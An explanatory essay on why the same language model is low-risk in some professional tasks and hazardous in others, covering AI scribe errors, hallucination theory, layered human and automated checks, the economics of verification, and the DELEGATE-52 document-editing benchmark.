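# Why the same AI model is safe in some professional tasks and hazardous in others

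## The question: one model, many tasks, different harm

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Programmers, lawyers, doctors and journalists often use the same model, which may draft code for one customer and court briefs or clinical notes for others. Its mistakes do very unequal harm. Some waste half a minute of a programmer's time, while others end up in a medical record or in front of a judge. The question is how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the task, meaning one piece of professional work with a definite output and recipient.

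The question rarely came up with older AI. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers used to build a separate model for each problem, such as deciding whether a bank should approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell, so judging the model was the same as judging its use. A general-purpose model has no single use to judge.

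### Two errors, followed to the end

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that adds a late fee to unpaid invoices. The fee should start the day after the due date. The model's version starts it on the due date itself, and nothing about the code looks odd. But the company keeps a test suite, a collection of small programs that run each function on inputs with known answers, and one test covers an invoice paid on the last permitted day. The right fee is zero, the function returns five dollars, and the test fails. The programmer changes one character and runs the suite again. No customer has seen the error. (The suite catches only what somebody thought to test, of course. Without that case the slip would have gone out to customers, and the first warning might have been a complaint.)

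The same model can also be used in an AI scribe, a product that transcribes a patient's consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 mock or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor who trusted the note could withhold it.

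No real patients took part in that study. In a clinic, the doctor would be the first to see the draft and would check it against memory, perhaps with the next patient waiting. An invented allergy would look like any other. Once the doctor signed the note, the entry would spread to other records. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, the emergency physician John Lee warned that an error in one note passes into the patient's problem list and into registries, and that the next AI summary treats it as confirmed history. Someone who later finds the allergy in three places will think it is well documented, even though all three entries come from the same wrong guess.

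Often, no one can go back to the conversation itself. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) note in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that deleting the audio immediately protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking the transcript later, and that vendors have no common standard for what to keep. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, some vendors delete the verbatim record. Even when a recording survives, someone needs a reason to listen to it.

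Errors like this occur in real clinics. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus." In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from clinicians using a scribe. They found that the most significant risks concerned medication and treatment, but could not say how large the overall risk was. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, found scribes making both kinds of error.

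### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text given everything before it. Its developers first train it to predict a vast body of existing writing (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour by training it further on particular kinds of answer (post-training). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the most basic problem to pretraining, which aims at plausible continuations that may not be true. When the model lacks a fact, the most likely continuation is still a confident sentence.

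*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Models rarely misspell because spelling has patterns that make the sorting easy. Birthdays are much harder to sort, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the person helps to tell them apart. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

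Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Most tests of models, however, give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one 2025 model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A year later, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reported that the problem persists in the best models. It is not inevitable, though, because a model can always abstain, as OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

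Fabrication means inventing something and presenting it as real, such as a court case no court heard, a quotation nobody spoke, or the aspirin allergy. The more common word is "hallucination", but many writers use it for any confident falsehood. Many errors are not fabrications. Of the 618 failures that Fox and colleagues verified, 23.1% were omissions, and others distorted something the speakers did say. Fabrication is a problem for readers because it fills a gap that would have alerted them to missing information. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. One failed to pick up a patient's name and supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

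A model's tone is little help in judging whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged more often when wrong than when right, 24.7% against 11.1%, so a "might" or an "I think" is worth noticing. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader can infer very little from the absence of one. In clinical notes, polished writing may even do harm. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a note which reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny needed to find its errors, such as a doctor's question recorded as a fact the patient reported.

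### What stands between an error and harm

The late-fee function and the visit note differ in what happens after the model has finished. A downstream check is anything at that stage that can reveal an error before it does harm, such as a test suite, an editor or a pharmacist. A counterparty check is a check by someone who has their own interest in finding the error, such as opposing counsel or the person quoted in a news story. An external record is a source outside the output that settles whether a claim is true, such as a published judgment or an audio recording. Someone still has to consult the record, but it lowers the verification cost, which is the time, skill and access needed to find out whether the output is right.

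A counterparty who sees the work before anyone acts on it is also a downstream check, but has a separate name because of its stronger motive to find errors. Opposing counsel gains by finding a false citation in a brief, whereas a colleague reviewing the same brief in the evening has a reason to finish quickly and go home.

A court brief has all of these protections at once, which makes them easy to conflate, but a task can have some without the others. A man quoted in a newspaper from an unrecorded interview is a motivated counterparty, but if he denies the words, nothing can settle the matter. A junior lawyer's internal memo cites a judgment that anyone could look up in a minute, but no opponent will ever read the memo, and possibly no second colleague will either. The late-fee function had a downstream check, the test suite, but no adversary or outside document.

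Patients can also be counterparties if the text reaches them, but they don't see a note that stays inside the clinic's system. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) reported on a woman who read a medical letter and found a history of drug use that the scribe had made up.

### What "safe" can mean, and for whom

Calling a model safe for a task can mean that it makes few errors, that few of its errors escape, or that the errors that escape do little harm. An error escapes when it passes every check and reaches a person who acts on it. These claims need different evidence. A model that gets the late-fee function wrong half the time is still safe in the second sense if the tests are thorough. A model that summarises film reviews for someone's private use can let every error escape without hurting anyone, which makes it safe in the third sense.

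Studies of AI scribes show how easily the frequency of errors, their severity and their escape past review can be confused. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at one Californian health system rate 356 AI-drafted notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained something that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. Of 960 notes with data on editing, 14.9% went through unedited. How many errors remained in the signed notes is unknown. Multiplying the last two percentages would not give the rate of dangerous errors that escaped review, because an unedited note may have been correct and a heavily edited one may still contain the error.

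Even the error rate depends on the standard reviewers apply. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, but when they re-reviewed a sample under different standards, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

Who is harmed also varies. It can be the user (a lawyer fined for a false citation), the client or patient, or a third party who had no dealings with either, such as a person misquoted in the news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. That finding needs care here because 198 of the incidents involved malicious use, such as fraud and deepfakes, which is different from an honest professional's mistake. The 23 incidents that Li and colleagues call improper use are more relevant.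 In these, people used AI for work that requires professional training or falls under industry standards, and did not properly review the result. When the people harmed had interacted with the system themselves, the most frequent failure was hallucination. These counts don't give a rate of harm, because workers who use AI without permission tend to hide it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody counts the uses that went well.

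Who bears the harm also affects the incentive to check the model's output. A programmer whose own program will crash has a strong reason to test it. When a doctor uses the model to save ten minutes on a note, the patient carries the risk. Conscience and professional duty still give the doctor real reasons to check the note, but they compete with the pressure to see waiting patients.

### Other explanations for the difference

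Perhaps the harm differs because the model is better at some tasks, not because of how its work is checked. The theory of Kalai and colleagues gives this some support, since code follows patterns, whereas a case citation or a patient's dose is closer to an arbitrary fact like a birthday. Sadi and colleagues found that all five of their models did worse on specialist questions than on general ones, with error rates of 57.4% and 34.0%. The gap is in the direction this explanation predicts, but I would not rely on its size, because more than half of the "specialist" questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

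The two accounts are also hard to separate. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can grade, so models may become good at the same tasks that have good automatic checks.

Another explanation is that the stakes differ. Piorkowski and colleagues give a clear example, in which a model with a fixed, fairly low rate of false summaries may be a minor risk when it summarises a film review but a serious one when it summarises a contract. Similarly, an error about a patient's allergy can kill, whereas an error about a late fee annoys a customer. Stakes must explain part of the difference in harm, but they cannot explain all of it if a checked task and an unchecked task with equal stakes turn out to do different amounts of harm.

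The difference in harm may also come from differences in users' skill. Among the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues, all using the same product, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that spread may be due to the type of work rather than skill, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology, though the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes. Programmers may also know these models' failings better than most doctors or lawyers do.

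The explanations make different predictions. If the model's skill alone determined safety, tasks with equal error rates and equal stakes would be equally safe, no matter who read the output. If the user's skill alone determined it, a careful person would catch about the same share of errors in every task. If checks matter in their own right, adding or removing one should change the harm even if the model, user and stakes stay the same.

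### Why the unit is the task

It would be simpler to rank professions and call coding safe and medicine dangerous. But a profession contains many tasks, and their protections differ. A pharmacist sees a prescription before the patient takes the drug; the visit note from the same appointment may get no second reader. A programmer's late-fee function runs through a test suite, while a script that the same programmer writes to produce one chart for a board meeting may run once, untested, and decide a budget. Piorkowski and colleagues draw a similar line between a broad domain such as hiring and a specific use such as analysing videos of job interviews, which brings risks of its own. (Their word for the specific thing is "use"; they keep "task" for the technique, such as summarising a document.)

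A single document can even include both safe and hazardous tasks for the same model. Yazdany's AI scribe drafts the history of a patient's illness, the part of the note that retells what the patient said. She does not use its draft of the assessment and plan, because writing that part is how she works out what to do.

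## Theory: how checks turn an error rate into harm

If checks matter in their own right, it helps to know how much they contribute to harm compared with the model's error rate. The simplest account multiplies the two. For one output of a given task,

expected harm = error rate × (1 − catch rate of the first check) × (1 − catch rate of the second check) × … × loss per escaped error

The catch rate is the share of errors that a check finds and corrects, so one minus the catch rate is the share that gets past it. A task with no checks has only the first and last factors.

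### Six escaped errors against thirty-five

A model's error rate alone can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30% of the functions a model writes are wrong. A test suite catches 90% of those errors, and a colleague reviewing the code catches 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 functions, 300 are wrong, 30 get past the tests and 6 (0.6% of the total) also get past the colleague.

The same model drafts replies to patients' messages, and only 5% of the drafts are wrong. Here the one check is a clinician who skims each draft and catches 30% of the errors. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are wrong, the clinician corrects 15, and 35 go out to patients, or 3.5%. The model errs a sixth as often on messages as on code, yet about six times as many errors get through. (Real catch rates have to come from experiments on professionals and on automatic checks, and they may look nothing like these.)

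A better model would help patients, but for messages to match code's rate of uncaught errors with the same clinician, the share of wrong drafts would have to drop from 5% to under 0.9%. Alternatively, the clinician could catch 88% of the errors instead of 30%. A small improvement to a weak check achieves little. Raising the share of errors caught from 30% to 35% stops one in fourteen of the errors that used to escape, whereas raising it from 90% to 95% stops half of them.

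The error rate in the formula should be measured in the same unit as the harm. If a brief has twenty citations, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. Using the 1% rate to calculate harm per brief would greatly underestimate the harm.

The last factor, the loss, can reverse the ranking. With the numbers above, code does more harm than messages if an escaped coding error does more than about six times as much damage as an escaped message error. A late fee charged too early costs five dollars and requires an apology, but a fault in infusion pump software could kill. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, draw the same contrast between delegating programming and research to AI: a buggy prototype wastes an afternoon, while a false research claim can mislead a whole field.

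Checks also change which kinds of errors remain. A clinician who reads quickly may fix a misspelt drug name and miss a plausible wrong dose. The errors that reach patients are then worse, on average, than the errors in the drafts, so measuring severity on the drafts will underestimate the harm.

### When two checks miss the same errors

The multiplication works only if each catch rate describes the errors that reach that check. In the example, the colleague caught 80% of the errors that the tests had missed. An employer is more likely to know what share of all errors the colleague finds when working alone.

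Suppose the colleague catches 80% of all the errors. The two checks together could then let through anything from none of the errors to a tenth of them. If the colleague catches every error the tests miss, none escape. If the colleague misses all of those errors too, the review adds nothing, and 30 functions in 1,000 (3%) escape. That is five times the 6 in 1,000 that would escape if the two checks' misses were unrelated.

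This could happen with the late fee if the programmer has misread the contract and believes the fee starts on the due date. The programmer will then write a test that requires a five-dollar fee on that day, and the faulty function will pass. A colleague who learned the rule from the programmer will not notice the error either, and may even read the code faster because it passed the test.

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of layered checks. He compared the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Many readers, including *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, take the holes to open and close at random. If they did, and independently in each slice, it would be right to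 multiply the checks' failure rates.

But Reason's own article gives grounds to doubt that checks fail independently. Reason wrote that mishaps are far from random, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Some of those circumstances are what Reason called latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before anything goes wrong, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts. On a short-staffed evening, the doctor skims the draft and the pharmacist skims the prescription, so one cause weakens both checks. *Hot cheese* notes that critics have called Reason's model static, but for anyone who wants to multiply catch rates, the bigger problem is that checks can fail together.

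This is a reason to prefer a second check that draws on different information, even a fairly weak one. If a customer notices only 30% of the billing errors that get past the tests, the escape rate falls from 3% to 2.1%, a larger reduction than the skilled colleague with the tests' blind spots achieves. Similarly, a patient who reads the visit note may know no medicine but does know whether anyone mentioned an aspirin allergy.

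### The same product in engineering

Engineers have long multiplied much the same three quantities. The aerospace and car industries use a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals took up in the 1990s. A team lists what could go wrong in a process and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on its severity, its probability and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital study of how tissue samples travel during surgery, defines detectability as the likelihood that staff could identify the failure before it reaches the next step or does harm.

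The detection score is therefore loosely related to the catch rate. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* gives a 1 to failures that staff would detect more than 90% of the time and a 10 to those they would detect less than 10% of the time, with equal steps between. Dividing the score by 10 therefore gives roughly the share of failures that staff would miss.

The frequency scores in that table work differently. A failure that happens once a day scores 9 and one that happens every three months scores 5, although the first is about ninety times as common.

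Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain the general fault in multiplying these scores. The scores are ranks, and a rank of 8 does not mean twice as much as a rank of 4, so their product has no clear meaning. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection has a product of 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity to each raises the first product to 256 but the second to only 216. The escaped-error formula avoids this problem as long as it uses real rates and real costs instead of scores out of ten.

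Shebl and colleagues also found a weakness that better arithmetic would not have fixed. When two hospital teams listed the ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong, neither included omitted doses, the most common failure in the hospitals' own incident reports. Omissions are hard to notice, whether a ward team or an AI scribe makes them, because they leave nothing on the page to see.

### When checking pays

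So far each catch rate has been a fixed number. In practice someone decides how hard to look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a rational worker would do. The worker can do a task by hand or give it to the AI, and in the second case also chooses how much effort to put into checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The expected cost is

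cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

Here d is the probability of giving the task to the AI and s is the checking effort. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI (close to nothing), and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The AI gets the task right with probability p_a, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker finds an error if there is one. The final term is the cost of redoing the work after finding an error. The worker always finds more errors with more effort, but each additional unit of effort reveals fewer than the one before and costs at least as much.

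The worker's second attempt can fail too. If p_w is the worker's chance of getting the task right, then a worker who gives every task to the AI gets a wrong result in a share (1 − p_a) × (1 − φ(s) × p_w) of tasks. This is the escaped-error formula for a single check with catch rate φ(s) × p_w.

How much effort will the worker choose? If success brings the worker a benefit b and failure a loss ℓ, the best s is the one that maximises

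(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The first part is the benefit of checking and the second is the effort it takes. If even the first minute of checking isn't worth the effort, the rational choice is not to check at all. That is more likely when the AI is seldom wrong, when redoing the work takes a lot of effort, when the worker is bad at spotting errors, or when the worker has little at stake. Only the worker's own stake counts here, so a patient's loss affects how much a doctor checks only to the extent that the doctor shares it.

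The worker's choice can also change abruptly. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14 points. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%, so handing a task to the AI unchecked lowers the worker's expected score by 1.4 points (10% of 14). A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore do the task by hand if that takes less than 1.4 points of effort, and will otherwise hand it over unchecked. If the effort rises from 1.3 to 1.5 points, the share of tasks that go wrong rises from 25% to 35%.

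The worker hands over either all such tasks or none, because the worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work that goes to the AI. At a cost of 1.5, switching makes the worker only 0.1 points better off. The employer loses 2.15 points, because it has 26 points at stake in each task and counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff.

It is unclear how sharp the jump is in real offices. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises ever faster as the worker delegates more, workers delegate part of the work and the jump becomes a gradual change, but the conflict of interest between worker and employer remains.

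In this theory, a better AI can make results worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7 points. A worker who needs 1.0 points of effort to do the task used to do it by hand and got 25% wrong. That worker now delegates it without checking, and 30% goes wrong.

Even a worker who keeps checking will check less as the AI improves. In the illustration, the best error-spotter loses 2 points by doing the task by hand. When the AI is wrong 35% of the time, this worker's most profitable amount of checking finds 59% of its errors. If a new AI is wrong a quarter as often, the same effort finds fewer errors, so the most profitable amount of checking falls and finds only 18% of them. Undetected errors then fall by half, although the AI's errors fell by three quarters. The exact figures depend on the functions that Huang and colleagues chose,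 but a reviewer's catch rate measured with today's model is likely to overstate the rate with a more accurate one.

The theory does not depend on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. It assumes the worker knows exactly how often the AI errs. Workers who overrate the AI delegate even more, and a tight time limit can rule out careful checking altogether, as it might for a doctor with a full waiting room.

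So far, the theory provides little evidence about real workers. Huang and colleagues fit it to data on one clinician from a public collection of chest X-ray readings. The clinician's readings were fully correct in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI's own readings were fully correct in 14. Reading with the AI took about a third less time. They infer from these figures that the clinician found about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference of two cases could easily be luck, and they present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the theory to data, not as a test of it.

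### What makes checking expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take up the cost of checking itself and ask why it varies so much between tasks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) They compare two costs. The cost to automate a task rises with its complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

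cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn whether work is correct. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, reports a malformed line within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. On this account, the burden of checking includes more than the expert's reading time, because whoever approves the work is also responsible for it for as long as an error could stay hidden.

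A firm will automate a task if the AI costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two thresholds divide tasks into four regimes. The table uses Catalini and colleagues' names for the regimes, but the professional tasks in it are not theirs.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | A professional task |
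|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Writing the late-fee function, with a test suite in place |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Drafting a visit note when the clinic deletes the audio |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Persuading a reluctant official to hand over a document |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Deciding how to tell a family that treatment is failing |

Tasks can move between rows. An external record lets people find errors sooner, so a clinic might move the visit note up a row by keeping its recordings and paying someone to compare a sample of notes with them. A citation to a published judgment already has such a record. The law can also move a task by making failure more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers where someone has to pay for mistakes, as in healthcare or finance. They expect the budget for checking to collapse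 where the harm is spread thinly over many people and nobody enforces the rules.

Hiring a better expert may not make checking cheaper. In an invented example, a law partner has four times an associate's experience and so checks work in a quarter of the time, but charges eight times as much per hour. The partner's check therefore costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a verification cost disease, and they suspect that it pushes high-stakes expert work towards the Runaway Risk Zone.

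They also expect experience to decline. People learn to check work partly by doing it, so if AI takes over routine drafting, the next generation of lawyers will have drafted less and may be worse at spotting a bad draft. Practice on simulated cases could make up for some of this, but it would cost money.

A firm can cut costs by having a second AI do the checking, but the checks may then not be independent. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the two systems share blind spots, the firm will record more and more of its output as verified while the real quality falls. In the coding example, the firm would believe its escape rate was 0.6% when it was 3%.

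The main objection to the theory is that it has no data behind it. Catalini and colleagues assume values for the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power, and estimate none of them, so nobody can use the equations to work out which row a given task belongs in or how fast it is moving. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an admiring interview with Catalini, gives a roughly accurate description of the paper as an economic model, a scenario document and a "civilisational warning".

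Two of the theory's assumptions also matter for sorting tasks. First, it treats a task as either affordable to verify or not, and it treats verified work as sound. The clinician who skims every message and catches 30% of the errors would count as verifying them, although most of the errors get through. Second, Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can carry out, such as a unit test (a test of one small piece of code), as part of production. Verification then includes only the checks that people alone can do, so it is scarce partly by definition. Their forecast that checking will fall ever further behind production relies on that choice. The comparison between tasks at a given moment does not need the forecast, and it is the more useful part of the paper here.

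### Work that nobody can judge afterwards

For many products the customer is the last check. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying and can judge wine by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) uses clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind, the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it.

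Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives examples of outcomes that do not show whether an expert's advice was right. A car with new brake shoes stops just as well whether or not the old ones were worn out, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who needed the operation. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can later start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something.

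The recipient of professional writing often cannot judge its quality from the outcome. Suppose a patient asks about a persistent cough, and a model drafts a reply that advises waiting two weeks. That advice may have been reckless even if the cough clears up, and if it turns out to be pneumonia, waiting may still have been right given what anyone knew at the time. Similarly, a client who loses a lawsuit can seldom tell whether the brief was poor or the case was weak. In the formula, the recipient of such work is a check with a catch rate near zero.

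Users can often judge code more easily, because they can see some errors themselves, such as a wrong late fee on an invoice. But customers can't tell from logging in to a website how safely it stores their passwords, so that code is also a credence good. Similarly, a patient who reads the note can recognise an invented allergy but can't judge the treatment plan below it.

The theory of credence goods was developed around dishonest experts and needs some adjustment for AI. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) ask in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* when experts have an incentive to exploit what their customers cannot know. A mechanic who replaces sound brake shoes knows that they didn't need replacing. But a doctor who sends out a model's draft after a quick look may be as unaware of an error in it as the patient is. Threatening to punish fraud will not help prevent such errors.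 Liability for the outcome might, since it gives the doctor more reason to check, but a patient who never suspects an error will never make a claim.

A lack of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. With the invented numbers above, a clinic that sends 1,000 replies a month would send 35 with errors, and it might receive no complaints.

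## Tests that hold the model fixed and change the task

To measure how error rates differ, researchers have to give the same model different tasks and score its work before anyone corrects it. Most of these tests stay within one field because experts have to write the right answers, and their time is expensive.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research test that doesn't need correct answers to compare against. It covers 52 professional domains, including Python code, accounting, crystallography and music notation. The researchers tested 19 models on it.

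### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

The method is to ask the model for an edit and then for its reverse. One test document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it has to merge those files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

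Suppose the model copies a payment of $48.20 as $42.80 while splitting the ledger. The wrong amount will still be there after the merge, and a program that compares the merged ledger with the original will flag it. Nobody has to work out beforehand what the category files should look like.

Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, each of which takes two interactions. They wrote five to ten different edits for each document and repeated some to fill the ten rounds. The documents were real ones found online, between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it did not need.

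Comparing documents letter by letter would give misleading scores. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms in a recipe alters more characters than changing it to 800 grams, but only the second change would ruin the dish. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a scoring program for each domain. The recipe program splits the text into ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. The researchers also tried scoring with a language model, but it tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals.

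### Nearly flawless in Python, a quarter lost overall

After 20 interactions, the three strongest models had deleted or changed about 25% of the content on average. The average across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows five of these models. A "large failure" is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one large failure |
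|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.1 (OpenAI) | 90.8% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT 4o (OpenAI) | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

These averages combine domains with very different losses. In Python, 17 of the 19 models brought the files back intact. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the average loss in Python at under 1%, while the strong models lost 19–34% across all domains.

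Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Since its overall average was 80.9%, its average in the other 41 must have been about 76%. So one model, working on documents of similar length for the same number of rounds, was almost perfect in some domains and lost an average of about a quarter of the content in the rest, and checking played no part in that difference.

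Code also loses content, and some other kinds of file lose less. Laban and colleagues compared broad categories using single round trips by GPT 5.2. Science and engineering files lost 2.7% of their content, code and configuration files 4.4%, and creative and media files 5.6%. Structured records, such as ledgers, lost 8.5%, and everyday documents, such as calendars, lost 10.1%. Repetitive text full of numbers survived better than ordinary prose, though these effects were small. Python did unusually well, even compared with other code.

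Document length also mattered. In a separate experiment across five domains, GPT 5.4 made the same edits to shorter and longer versions of a document. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4% on versions of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on versions of about 10,000. A bookkeeper who tries the model on one month's ledger and then gives it the whole year's is in effect giving it a different task.

A short trial can also hide differences between models. After one round trip, GPT 5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.1%, but they finished at 48.3% and 64.1% respectively. Varied edits are also harder than repeated ones. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated one edit ten times, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied.

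Sudden large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. A model would complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in the first round trip in only 6.5% of runs, so someone who tried it on a single edit would usually have formed a good impression of it.

Stronger models also made errors that were harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and it is easy to notice that a ledger has shrunk by half. For the two Claude models, roughly three quarters of the loss came from content that was still present but wrong.

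### What a round trip misses

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows that the content survived the editing, but not that the individual edits were good. If the model files a pizza bill under travel, for example, the merge will still return the bill to its place in the ledger and the score will be perfect. A model that ignored every instruction would also get a perfect score. To check whether models were ignoring instructions, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify more than 12,000 editing steps. The tested model had attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of them, but about one step in six was only a partial attempt, so the scores may be slightly too high.

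The Python result has the same weakness. It shows that models can rearrange existing code and restore it without damage, but it is no evidence that they would write code that starts charging a late fee on the right day.

Scores from different domains are only roughly comparable, because someone had to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong ingredient or a wrong payment. Laban and colleagues made sure that deleting a given share of a document lowers its score by at least that share, but the scoring still involves some judgement. Scoring choices could easily explain the gap between ledgers and calendars, though the gap between Python and the average is probably too wide for them to explain.

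The edits also had to be reversible, which rules out most summarising, cutting and rewriting for style, all of which lawyers, doctors and journalists often want. For example, a round-trip test wouldn't work for an AI scribe, because nobody can reconstruct a consultation from the visit note.

Models can also make errors by leaving text unchanged when it should change. If a scientist corrects a result from 40% to 4%, a later sentence that calls the effect "large" has to change too. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests models on such knock-on changes in scientific manuscripts, and the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the hard ones. A round-trip test would not detect this kind of error, because the neglected sentence becomes correct again when the number changes back.

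### Better tools and newer models

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools to read and write files and run Python, a setup they describe as basic. The models did 6 points worse on average with the tools than without them after 20 interactions. Microsoft, which sells AI office software, adds that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated verification and specialised tools, and that DELEGATE-52 does not measure whether users get their work done.

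*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives some support to the claim about tools. It tested models on an office software exam with a reference score of 95.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 32.6 points more than when it had to answer in one go. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, a gain of 16.4 points. The agents had an hour per task, could choose their tools freely, and could run and repair their code, so it is unclear which of these helped most.

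Both of those models are newer than any in DELEGATE-52, whose absolute scores are probably out of date. OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on it in 16 months. But other tests from 2026 also show large differences between tasks. In *DocOps* (2026), success rates fell to near zero on long, complex jobs in Excel, where one formula depends on another, while work on PDFs held up relatively well.

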